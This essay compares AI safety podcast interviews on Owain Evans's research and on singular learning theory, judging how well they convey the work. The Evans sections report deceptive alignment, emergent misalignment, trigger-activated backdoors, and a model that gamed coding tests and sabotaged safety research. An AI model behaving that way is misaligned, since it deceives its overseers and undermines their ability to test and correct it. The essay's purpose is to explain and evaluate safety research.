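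He did try to measure what the film taught people. He polled 21 people before and after an early screening at an AI conference, and their understanding of the different positions on the bill rose by 1.4 points. A small group at an AI conference is unlikely to resemble the general public, but the poll was a more direct test of learning than anything in the 52-video proposal, which set a target only for the number of videos.

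In the summer of 2025 Trazzi began posting clips of his own footage on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. When he ran out, he cut clips from other people's interviews, and these reached far more people. In *Grow an AI Safety Tiktok Channel to Reach Tens of Millions*, Trazzi asked donors for about $2,000 a week to fund this work. His Manifund account lists gifts of $29,700 for it, about three times what other people had given towards the 52 videos.

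The clips got about five million views in the project's first four weeks. One clip, in which former Google head Eric Schmidt predicted what AI would do within a year or two, got 1.2 million. Trazzi spent five or six hours a day looking through podcasts for good moments, then another two or three editing and uploading. He saw his job as amplifying people who were already doing original work but had no time to find and package the best parts.

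A clip like this depends on someone else having recorded the long conversation, and it is too short to explain a paper. It could still lead viewers to longer material, as Trazzi hoped repeated exposure would. Early on, only about 0.5% of viewers clicked through to his profile, which then had no link to anything longer.

He also made a video about a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, which had 87,000 views. Trazzi thinks it may have prompted Demis Hassabis, the company's head, to say a couple of weeks later that he would pause AI development if everyone else did. His evidence is the timing and comments from friends at the company, but a journalist might well have asked Hassabis about a pause without the video. By 2026 Trazzi was organising protest marches on AI companies in San Francisco.

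### Keeping a show going alone

Money was an obvious difficulty. At the rate Trazzi later charged for clips, his Patreon income would have paid for about two hours of work a month. He had asked for well under half of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid per episode of AXRP, and got a quarter of the total from other people. Filan had other income, whereas Trazzi was asking donors to fund the show as his job.

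More money might not have saved the show, however. Trazzi gave no reason for closing it, and he may have come to prefer films and campaigning. The documentary left him short of money too. He later said he had paid himself for only two of the eight or nine months he spent on it. Filan's episodes have been irregular even though he has had a salary.

Because Trazzi did everything himself, The Inside View was cheap and flexible. He could film someone he had met at a party two days earlier, or release a year-old recording because he had changed his mind about it. But any other project took time from the interviews. When the documentary took up his autumn in 2024, he had no co-host to record the conversations he had planned in San Francisco and no editor to finish them.

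## Owain Evans interviewed on both shows

Owain Evans, who studies how language models behave when trained in unusual ways, has given long interviews to both Trazzi and Filan. He has a background in philosophy and cognitive science, worked on alignment at Oxford, and directs TruthfulAI, which 80,000 Hours describes as a non-profit studying the psychology of large language models.

The Inside View released Trazzi's 136-minute interview with Evans in August 2024. AXRP released Filan's, *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, on 6 June 2025, and it is about as long. Trazzi asked about two papers from the summer of 2024, and Filan asked about three later ones. Most of the five papers are about what a model learns in training without being told directly, including facts about itself.

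### The papers Trazzi asked about

The first paper, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023), calls a model situationally aware if it is aware that it's a model and can recognise whether people are testing it or using it. Evans, a co-author, gave Trazzi a broader definition, in which the model must know what it is, know its immediate surroundings, and be able to act sensibly on both. GPT-4 inside ChatGPT, for example, would have to know that it is GPT-4 and that it is talking to a user in a web app.

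The worry behind this is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when people are evaluating it and harmfully when they aren't. A model that can't tell the two situations apart would have difficulty doing this.

In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine and colleagues (2024) built the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, and tested 16 models on it. Some questions are factual, such as when the model was released. Others ask the model to tell its own writing from a person's, or to work out whether a prompt comes from training or from a test. Every model beat chance, and chat models did better than the base models they were built from, which have only learned to continue text.

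The harder tasks require a model to use information about itself. In one, the prompt gives humans and AIs different instructions, and the model has to follow the one for AIs, for example by answering in German. In another, the model writes "0 1" fifty times and must then continue with something extremely unlikely. Almost any text that begins that way continues with more zeros and ones, so a model that imitates its training data will fail.

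In a third task, the model must choose two random words and output one with 70% probability and the other with 30%. Evans explained to Trazzi that imitation fails here too. Even if the training data contained many correct answers, each would be a single word, and the words would differ from one answer to the next. A model copying the overall pattern would therefore spread its probability across many words instead of two.

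The second paper Trazzi covers is about out-of-context reasoning. Evans uses this term for reasoning whose premises and steps appear nowhere in the prompt or the model's written answer. In a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, he had described it as reaching conclusions without chain of thought, or written working. The reasoning happens inside the network, where researchers find it much harder to read.

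In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. In one task, each training document gave a single pair of numbers from an unnamed function such as f(x) = 3x + 1. One pair isn't enough to identify the function, because f(4) = 13 fits any line ax + b with 4a + b = 13. After training, the researchers asked the model to write f as a line of Python, with no examples in the prompt and without working through the problem in writing first. It often wrote the function correctly, so it must have combined many examples during training.

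In another task, the documents gave distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. The model identified the city as Paris and could answer further questions about it. A third task used single flips of a biased coin. Evans said it might take 50 or 100 flips to distinguish different levels of bias. That is about right, because over 100 flips the share of heads typically differs from the true rate by four or five percentage points, so a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is only just distinguishable from one at 80%.

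### The papers Filan asked about

Filan began with *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), which tests whether a model has information about itself that an observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, even though both had trained on the same records. This advantage held on simple tasks but disappeared on more complex ones.

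*Tell me about yourself*, by Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risky gambles, without describing the behaviour or training the models to predict their own. When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky gambles said they were risk-seeking, and a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. This is another example of out-of-context reasoning, but here the unstated fact is about the model itself.

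That experiment led to the third paper, *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Tan and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides. When they asked the insecure-code model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

They followed this up with a larger experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. These answers included proposals that AIs should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for Nazis. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

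In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the bad code alone was not enough, and the apparent intent behind it mattered. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. This second model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

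### Papers and conversations compared

Trazzi asked when models would reach the top of the situational awareness benchmark. Evans said the best model at the time, Claude 3.5, scored 54, a realistic maximum was about 90, and the best score had been rising by about ten points a year. He estimated roughly three years, though his figures give 3.6 years, or early 2028. He based the forecast on the best model in each of three years and warned that it could easily be wrong in either direction, because models were barely beating chance on a handful of the tasks.

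He also said the benchmark had 12,000 questions and had been tested on 19 models, but the abstract gives more than 13,000 questions and 16 models. The team probably tested more models after writing the abstract, which names Claude 3 Opus as the top scorer. Neither discrepancy would seriously mislead a listener.

The meaning of a high score is a more serious matter. Evans said the team had set no danger threshold, that he was uncertain what a score of 90 would imply, and that memorisation or specialised training might produce one. Trazzi then concluded that above 90 "you wouldn't be able to really trust safety benchmarks anymore". Evans replied "That's the idea", but added only that such a model would seem to have some of the skills needed for deception. Listeners are likely to remember Trazzi's version, which is shorter and more alarming.

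The result that surprised Evans most involved the base version of GPT-4. When asked to describe itself and its situation, with no mention of AI, the model discussed AI in 15 of 20 answers. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Trazzi suggested that the training data might have contained conversations between people and AIs. Evans largely agreed, and thought the model was more likely responding to prompts that resembled questions people ask AIs than drawing on any deeper knowledge of itself. He still found the result interesting, because he guessed that text from before the end of 2021 contained very few conversations between people and AIs. The interview gives a better sense of how much to believe the result than the result alone would, because Evans says he prefers the less exciting explanation.

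Treutlein, Choi and colleagues present *Connecting the Dots* as a first step towards finding out whether a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from its training data. Evans explained the idea to Trazzi by analogy with a censored document. If the same fact is crossed out on thousands of pages, a careful reader might work it out from the surrounding text. He added that models were nowhere near able to do this, and that crossing out facts may not be the most realistic way to filter data, since a developer could delete whole documents. He called the task with two mixed functions "not that impressive" and said its purpose was to rule out the theory that the model needs a name, such as f, to attach the hidden fact to.

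Evans also told Trazzi that he had informally polled alignment researchers before running the experiments, and that they had predicted failure for most of the results. "I'd like to have harder evidence that this is really surprising," he said. His group collected such evidence before publishing *Emergent Misalignment* by giving researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asking how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited this finding against people who said afterwards that they had expected the result.

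On AXRP, the main simplification comes in Filan's introduction, where he describes models "acting comically evil" in response to innocuous questions but leaves out how rarely they did so. Even on the selected questions, about four in five answers were not misaligned. Filan does return to the point in a topic titled "Why so hammy, and so infrequently evil?" Both parts of that question are worth asking. A model with a hidden plan would have no reason to announce that it admired Hitler, so the answers look more like someone playing a villain than like deceptive alignment. And if training had given the model a stable bad goal, it would probably have shown up in more than 6% of the answers to questions chosen in advance.

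### What each host asked and didn't ask

Trazzi's questions were mostly about consequences. He asked whether releasing the dataset could help people build more dangerous systems, whether governments should sound the alarm when models do well on it, and whether companies should stop models from writing out their reasoning. He also raised other people's objections, the best of which came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher. Byrnes had argued that models already represent simple functions, so fine-tuning might only attach a new name to an old function.

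Evans thought this might be part of the explanation. He pointed out that the models had learned a wide range of functions, such as x − 176, and mixtures of two functions. But he agreed that the model might represent f in the same way as a function it already knew, and said that preliminary follow-up work supported this. He suggested first training a model on a complicated function it represents badly, then testing whether it had become better at learning and describing that function from scattered examples.

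Filan spent roughly the first 50 minutes on *Looking Inward*, and several of his topics concern whether the experiment measured what its title implies. One is "Does 'Looking Inward' test introspection, or something else?" The doubt is fair, because the two models differ in more than their access to themselves. The first model might predict its own answer by working out what it would say and then describing that, which requires no special awareness of its internal states. Trazzi did not ask Evans a comparable question about the situational awareness benchmark, but Evans himself warned that a model might find a shortcut to a high score.

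Trazzi also didn't follow up on some answers. Evans said that before publishing *The Reversal Curse*, which found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", his team had asked someone at a top AI company how much the paper would speed up AI progress. He didn't say what the person answered, and Trazzi didn't ask. Employees of AI companies know a lot about this question but are hardly neutral about it. Trazzi also didn't ask how often the models succeeded on most of the tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, though he offered his own figure of about 10% for the mixed functions.

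Some of the people asking the questions had worked with Evans. Trazzi's question about speeding up AI came on Twitter from Max Kaufmann, a co-author of *The Reversal Curse*. Evans's older homepage lists a 2017 online book that he wrote with Filan and others. Nathan Labenz rebroadcast Trazzi's interview on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, as *Leading Indicators of AI Danger* in October 2024, and was a co-author of *Emergent Misalignment* four months later. It helps that these people understood the work, but it also means that neither interview came from an outsider who doubted that such research was worthwhile, although Evans told Trazzi that many academics doubt that language models have anything like self-awareness.

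The Inside View interview has more for a newcomer looking for a project. Evans said his team had tested only two models with chain of thought, and that someone could take a base model and see how little fine-tuning it would take to raise its score. He also suggested finding a version of the out-of-context tasks that a small model could partly do, then testing larger and larger models. He thought people could start on some of this without much research experience. He also thought they overrated the need for expensive computing, since anyone could fine-tune GPT-4 cheaply through OpenAI's service. A few months later, his group made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it through that service.

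### Emergent misalignment in 2026

Filan's topics include "Why emergent misalignment?" Evans had answered that question six weeks before the episode came out, in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025). He argued that the training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and does nothing to keep the model well-behaved elsewhere. He also reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 and appeared in models not yet trained on human preferences. In February, Mowshowitz had asked a chatbot whether the effect would appear in a base model, and it had put the chance at 85%.

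Evans's explanation has held up, but it was incomplete. A model trained on bad examples could learn to do harm only on the subject of those examples, or it could become harmful in general. Both outcomes fit the training data equally well. Evans's argument explains why training permits the second, but not why training favours it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, using models trained to give bad medical advice. They trained some of the models to minimise L + λD, where L is the usual measure of how badly a model fits the examples, D measures how far its answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how much D counts. This produced a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal, whereas training without the second term produced general misalignment. The general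 version was easier to learn. It fitted the data with a smaller change to the model's weights, and random disturbances to those weights damaged it less.

Another part of the explanation came from OpenAI later in June 2025, too late for the AXRP interview. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside affected models that was linked to villainous characters in the original training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also returned a misaligned model to normal. The link to villainous characters fits the "hammy" answers well, since a model playing a stock villain would sound like one. In the 2026 interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours was still amazed that a model could have something like an "evilness dial".

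Two rival explanations have less support. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, attributed the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on rather than the whole model. Misalignment peaked with a medium-sized add-on, of rank about 50. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect both with the smallest possible add-on and by training the whole model (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The add-on's size may affect the strength of the effect, but it can't be the whole cause.

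A LessWrong post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argued that the training had removed the model's restraint without giving it bad aims. In the original paper, Betley and colleagues had also fine-tuned a control model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model, which usually refused, but gave many fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. If the insecure-code model had merely lost its filter, it should have complied more often than the control and given fewer misaligned answers.

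The most worrying follow-up came from Anthropic in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks of the kind the company uses in training, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model became misaligned in other ways too. When they used it as a coding assistant on their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. The original experiment used deliberately bad examples, whereas here the bad behaviour came from the model's own attempts to score well.

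They also found a partial remedy. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by at least three quarters. This matches the computer security class in the earlier paper, where the same behaviour did not lead to broader misalignment when it had an innocent reason. Evans has since posted *Conditional misalignment*, which reports that such remedies can hide the problem, so that a model looks normal on ordinary questions but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training.

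Evans's publication list shows the emergent misalignment paper as an oral presentation at ICML 2025, and a version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. By 2026, researchers had found emergent misalignment in models of many sizes and with training data on medicine, finance and extreme sports, but they were much less able to predict which data would cause it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Evans's group trained a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a fondness for Wagner, that together matched Hitler's biography, and the model took on a Hitler persona. Qureshi (2026), introducing the interview she recorded with Evans at the end of June, describes one example as especially dangerous because its training data would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

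The Hitler experiment brings together the subjects of both podcasts. The model combines scattered facts, as it did with the distances to Paris, but here it infers who it is supposed to be.

### Listening without reading

Someone who heard only Trazzi's interview would understand out-of-context reasoning well. Evans goes through the 3x + 1 example twice, the second time after Trazzi restates it in his own words, which is more explanation than the abstract of *Connecting the Dots* has room for. The listener would also correctly think that the ability was weak in 2024. But they would have little idea how often the models failed, and might believe that a particular score on the benchmark would make safety tests worthless.

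The transcript of *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* credits the benchmark to "Rudolf Kadlec" instead of Rudolf Laine and lists "Dmitrii Torbunov" instead of Dami Choi. In the passage on GPT-4's base model, many phrases appear twice or run into the wrong speaker's turn, which makes one of the most interesting results in the interview the hardest to follow. AXRP's transcripts are safer to quote.

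Someone who heard only Filan's interview would know about the doubts over introspection and that the misaligned model usually behaved well, but their explanation of why it went wrong would have been out of date by the end of the month, when the OpenAI paper appeared. Evans has also written a short primer on out-of-context reasoning, with a reading list, which is a quicker way to learn the basic ideas than either recording. Unlike the primer, the recordings include Evans answering objections he didn't choose, such as the one from Byrnes.

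## Singular learning theory: an agenda explained in conversation

Evans could explain most of his experiments with an example or two. Singular learning theory (SLT) is mathematics, so it is a harder test of how much people can learn from a recorded conversation. *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), from May 2024, is a full-length interview with a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), from that November, is an 18-minute interview with the executive director of Timaeus, a non-profit that applies the theory to AI safety. The agenda was growing quickly in those years, and its history is documented well enough to check whether the interviews contributed much to that growth.

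### Why counting parameters misleads

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In simpler statistical models such as linear regression, changing a parameter changes the predictions, but in a neural network it often doesn't. For example, with the most common kind of artificial neuron, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out doesn't change the network's behaviour. Roughly speaking, statisticians call a model regular if every change to its parameters changes its predictions, and singular if some changes don't.

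People often judge a model's complexity by counting its parameters, since a model with more parameters can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. This count overstates the complexity of singular models. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent about 20 years developing a theory that uses a better measure instead, the learning coefficient (λ).

Watanabe's theory is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of the parameters. It spreads its belief over all of them, then shifts belief towards the settings that fit the data well. The free energy of a region of settings shows how much belief ends up there, and a lower free energy means more belief. After n examples, the free energy F is roughly

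F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the best settings in the region fit the data, and λ log n is a penalty for complexity. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, but it can be much smaller in a singular model.

Suppose a regular model has two parameters and the loss w₁² + w₂². The loss is zero only when both parameters are zero. The settings with loss below a tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so dividing ε by 100 also divides the area by 100. The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε in that area. Here it is 1, which is half the number of parameters.

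Now change the loss to w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form two lines that cross at the origin. A loss below ε means that w₁w₂ is smaller than √ε in size. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, these settings cover an area of 4√ε(1 + log(1/√ε)). Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the area shrinks with the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. The model has two parameters but is about as complex as a regular model with one. At a tolerance of 0.0001, about 5.6% of the possible settings are good enough, compared with 0.008% in the regular model. (The logarithm also lowers the free energy a little further, by log log n.)

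The formula implies that a learner's preferred solution can change suddenly as it sees more data. Suppose one solution's λ is 2 lower than its rival's, but its loss is 0.01 higher. This simpler solution has the lower free energy until about 1,450 examples, after which its higher loss outweighs its lower complexity and belief moves to the more accurate solution. SLT researchers call this shift a phase transition.

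Developers instead train networks with gradient descent, which starts from one setting and adjusts it in small steps that reduce the loss. Much of the agenda depends on gradient descent behaving enough like a Bayesian learner, which nobody has proved in general.

### What it might do for alignment

The first proposal for using SLT in alignment was developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by watching it form during training. Trazzi interviewed Hoogland about it for The Inside View in July 2023, ten months before the Murfet episode, in *Jesse Hoogland on Developmental Interpretability*. Hoogland said that a dangerous ability might become hard to remove once a model has it, so researchers want to know when it first appears. He compared a phase transition to cooling a magnet. Below a certain temperature, the metal suddenly acquires a north pole, and a tiny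 push decides which way it points. Trazzi asked whether slightly different weights could similarly decide whether a model became deceptive. Hoogland called that speculative and offered a small compression network as a firmer example.

Murfet gave Filan a broader reason for the research, which he took from the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Companies mostly try to align a model by adding examples of good behaviour to its training. But some patterns in the data are much deeper than others. Arithmetic, for instance, explains many different observations. A model's abilities may rest on deep patterns and its good behaviour on shallow ones, which might fail first in unfamiliar situations. Murfet hopes that measures like λ could eventually show which structures in a network are robust. He told Filan that this story motivates the research but does not yet have much support.

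The agenda also has more practical aims. In early 2025, Timaeus was working with the UK government's AI Security Institute to find out whether λ could distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a test from one that has learned the underlying skill.

### The mathematics aloud

Filan first asks Murfet what singular learning theory is. Murfet's answer soon depends on whether "the map from parameters to models is injective", meaning that no two parameter settings give the same model, and on the Fisher information metric, which he does not explain. A newcomer would probably be lost within a few minutes.

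Filan then restates the idea in terms of symmetries, such as scaling one neuron up and another down, and adds that at some settings you can move one way or another, but not both at once. This describes the two crossing lines in w₁²w₂² well. Murfet says the restatement is mostly correct but that symmetry is "really not a sufficient concept", and talks about degeneracy instead. Filan asks him what that means. The listener hears a plausible simplification and its limits before the definition of the better term, whereas a textbook would probably go straight to the definition.

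In the clearest explanation, Murfet asks listeners to imagine ten variables and a loss that is the sum of eight of their squares. Two variables can then change without affecting the loss, and the learning coefficient is 8/2, or 4. A listener who remembers some school algebra could follow this without seeing it written down.

But the example leaves out the most unusual part of the theory. Murfet's numerical examples are all sums of squares, for which you can find λ by counting the variables that affect the function and dividing by two. That rule gives the wrong answer for w₁²w₂², where both parameters matter at most settings but λ is 1/2, not 1. Murfet does warn that counting squares is "not how it's defined". Without a counterexample, though, a listener could reasonably conclude that λ is an ordinary parameter count with the useless ones removed, and wonder why anyone needs algebraic geometry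 to calculate it.

The free energy formula doesn't come up until the fifth of the episode's twelve sections, while Murfet is explaining how the starting weights affect training. He describes it in words as n times roughly the average loss, plus the coefficient times log n, plus smaller terms. He and Filan then discuss whether a constant could matter more than log log n. This exchange is easier to follow in the transcript, where readers can look back at the formula instead of having to remember it. Murfet also draws curves in the air to describe how a quantity changes with a network's depth. Filan asks, "Like a bouncing behavior with larger bounces?", which helps people who can't see Murfet, and the transcript includes a note in brackets.

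Conversation is much better at conveying how far to trust a result. The abstract of *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Edmund Lau and colleagues, describes a way of estimating λ near a particular setting and reports using it on deep linear networks (a simplified kind of network) with up to 100 million parameters, and on image and language models. Murfet, who worked on the method, told Filan that he had been "extremely pessimistic" about measuring λ in large models. He was surprised when it worked in deep linear networks, where mathematicians know the correct answer. For language models, he said, "we have basically no idea" whether the values are accurate, but he had more confidence in how they change during training, a distinction missing from the abstract.

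To use the method, however, you need the paper. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at nearby settings − loss at the chosen setting)

where β controls how far the nearby settings may spread. For a sum of d squares, the average rise in loss is d/2 divided by nβ, so the formula gives d/2, as it should. Murfet conveys the general idea aloud when he says that the coefficient has a sensible interpretation in terms of what happens to the loss when you disturb the weights. He also names the sampling technique, which takes gradient steps with added noise. But a researcher would still need to choose β, the step size and the strength of the pull back to the starting point, and would find that hard to learn by ear.

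Hoogland's episode is shorter and harder to follow. He explains the refined learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of one part of a network, or its complexity on one type of data. He had applied it to attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words. Induction heads, which help a model continue patterns it has already seen, became more complex when he measured them on computer code, and one of them specialised in punctuation and syntax. He also mentions multigram heads, previous-token heads and path ablations, without explaining all of these terms.

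Filan then asks him "what actually happened", including which tool he used and what he noticed. Hoogland says that heads in both layers of a small model first memorised short sequences of words. After that, the coefficient fell in the first layer but kept rising in the second, which suggested that information was moving between them. The researchers confirmed this with more conventional tests, disabling particular heads, and found that the two layers had begun to work together on nested brackets and quotation marks. Hoogland admits that they still don't fully understand the model, even though it has only two layers.

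Spoken references are less reliable. Filan called the new measure the "restricted" coefficient, and Hoogland told him the name had changed. Murfet had called part of it "weight-restricted" six months earlier. When Filan asked for the title of a post that Hoogland had cited, Hoogland could only guess at it and say that it had "Hackathon" in the name.

In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a written dialogue on LessWrong, kave reports that a colleague found the conversation a better starting point than the existing explanations but was still confused. This is one person's experience, but it fits the two episodes. *Singular learning theory for dummies*, a beginner's guide based on Hoogland's written work, grades each part of the mathematics by difficulty and marks the hardest parts as ones its author took on trust. AXRP listeners have to take more on trust,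 and they have no such labels.

### Criticism and replies

When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it wrote that it considered the strongest criticism of developmental interpretability to be that phase transitions happen in some networks, but it was unclear how common they are (Timaeus). Filan made a related objection in his interview, saying that the loss usually falls smoothly as large language models train, without the plateaus and sudden drops that a phase transition might cause.

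Murfet replied that a large model learns many things at once. One structure may be forming abruptly while the model steadily memorises the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. His group had found four or five stages in the training of a language model with three million parameters, most of them barely visible in the loss. He said it was still unknown whether this holds for very large models. Timaeus had already started calling these changes "developmental stages", because they were not necessarily fast in terms of training steps. The new name is reasonable, but the claim is now weaker than the one about sudden transitions that first attracted interest.

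Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had attended an SLT workshop, made a different criticism in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. He argued that SLT does not explain why networks generalise, meaning why they do well on examples they have never seen. A large network could fit its training data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data, yet training usually finds one that works. Some explanations of SLT had suggested that training finds solutions with a low λ, and that these are simple.

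Skalse's counterexample is a model that learns polynomials,

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the model sees one data point, where x and f(x) are both 1, the natural guess is f(x) = 1. Skalse argued that the theory favours f(x) = x⁴ because that solution leaves more parameters free to change. The details are not quite right, because a squared product such as w₁²w₂² contributes 1/2 to λ however many parameters it contains. The two solutions therefore tie at λ = 5/2, and x⁴ is ahead only on the small log log n term. But Murfet agreed in the comments that someone could build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ, which is enough for Skalse's argument.

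Murfet replied that he thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He had met people who believed that SLT had explained both, and he accepted that some introductory posts had encouraged the mistake. He thought the theory's value lay in understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges, and Skalse agreed that it might be useful there. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the posts, was less apologetic and argued that almost nobody had heard of SLT at the time, so it made sense to get people's attention first and add the qualifications later.

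Six months later, Filan put a version of Skalse's criticism to Murfet, who recognised where it came from. In his answer, Murfet said that a Bayesian learner's excess error on new data is about λ/n, then gave several reasons why this might not apply to networks trained by gradient descent. The answer is careful but hard to follow, and he didn't repeat his admission that people had been misled. The comment thread is clearer and more candid on this point than the interview, partly because Skalse was there to disagree.

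In 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob, whose work Hoogland had cited on AXRP, questioned whether Watanabe's formula describes real networks at all. The formula is exact only as the amount of data grows without limit while the network stays the same size, and small imperfections can remove the singularities it depends on. In the two-parameter example, adding the tiny term 0.000001(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss w₁²w₂² leaves only one perfect setting and raises the exact λ from 1/2 to 1, but a measurement with a billion examples would still give something closer to 1/2. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob praises Timaeus for its measurements and argues that they are valuable, but that researchers should not assume singularities explain the results. If he is right, most of the practical tools would still work but would lose some of their theoretical justification.

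Filan asked Murfet about the worry that a better theory of learning would help companies build more dangerous systems. Murfet answered that AI had advanced with almost no theory, whereas alignment might be impossible without it. He would reconsider if progress in AI stalled and theory looked likely to restart it. He added that his answer might look "extremely foolish just six months from now". Timaeus had promised in its launch announcement to set up "institutional forms" to manage the risk.

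### How the agenda grew

Watanabe set out the theory in two textbooks, which LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* page calls the grey book and the green book. Murfet opened the grey one while looking for a way to study deep learning, thought it must be "some kind of crazy theory", and put it away for a while. Few people worked on the subject apart from Watanabe's students and collaborators, mostly in Japan.

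Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later worked with Hoogland on the agenda, then emailed Murfet to ask whether SLT could help with alignment. Murfet missed the first email and said no when Oldenziel persisted. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and talking to people he knew, especially his former student Matt Farrugia-Roberts. He had also begun to doubt whether it was worth spending decades on mathematics that machines might soon do for a few cents.

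Hoogland introduced the theory to many LessWrong readers in January 2023 with *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. He wrote the post as a MATS participant mentored by Evan Hubinger. Carroll's series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a distillation in Olah and Carter's sense, followed in June. A workshop took place in Berkeley later that month.

The agenda was already attracting attention when Filan and Trazzi became interested in it. Hoogland had told Filan about the theory at an effective altruism conference, and several other people had mentioned it, including Quintin Pope, a guest on AXRP. Filan then took a week off to attend the workshop's lectures. He says that at some point in 2023, SLT seemed to be all that anyone was talking about. Trazzi recorded his interview with Hoogland shortly after the workshop.

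By the end of 2023 there had been further events in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford (Timaeus). Timaeus had started with a $142,000 Manifund grant, led by donors including Hubinger and Ryan Kidd of MATS. By February 2024 its staff had given talks at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. By the time Murfet spoke to Filan, MATS participants were also studying how networks develop in stages, and Murfet said about ten times as many people were interested in SLT as when he began.

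| Date | Event | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Timaeus launches | 4 | $145,000 initial budget |
| February 2024 | First progress report | 6 | Enough to last until October |
| May 2024 | Murfet on AXRP | | |
| November 2024 | Hoogland on AXRP | | |
| Early 2025 | Report on 2024 | 8 | About $2.5 million for 2025 |
| June–July 2026 | Timaeus staff help found Resolution | 40–80 planned within two years | $160 million grant |

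The Murfet episode therefore can't have caused the first wave of growth. Timaeus added two people in the four months before its first report and two in the year or so after it. Most of the money came later, so the episodes could have helped Timaeus raise it. But by then Timaeus also had much better results, including measurements on models with billions of parameters and several papers that confirmed predictions of the theory. Funding did not rise steadily, since one of its later proposals on Manifund fell short of its target (Timaeus).

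In his AXRP interview, Hoogland said the organisation's outreach included giving a lot of talks, running events, and approaching researchers whose questions SLT might help to answer. He didn't mention podcasts, although he had already been on one and was recording another.

The episodes may have had a smaller effect that these figures wouldn't show. Filan's transcript of the Murfet interview scored 72 points on LessWrong, more than his interviews with Jan Leike (55) and Neel Nanda (45). Hoogland's written introduction from January 2023 scored 179, so it probably reached more people on that site, though neither score includes people who listened to the audio. At the end of the interview, Murfet invited listeners to join a Discord server and ask him for a project that suited their background. Some may have done so, but neither interview gives a way to count them, and Timaeus's progress reports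 don't record how its staff and collaborators first heard of the theory.

Later appearances make AXRP's effect even harder to isolate. Hoogland and Murfet gave a long interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. Hoogland also gave a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, in 2025 and appeared in Manifold's *AI DOOM* in 2026. Someone who took up SLT in 2026 could have heard about it from any of these, from a MATS mentor or from a friend.

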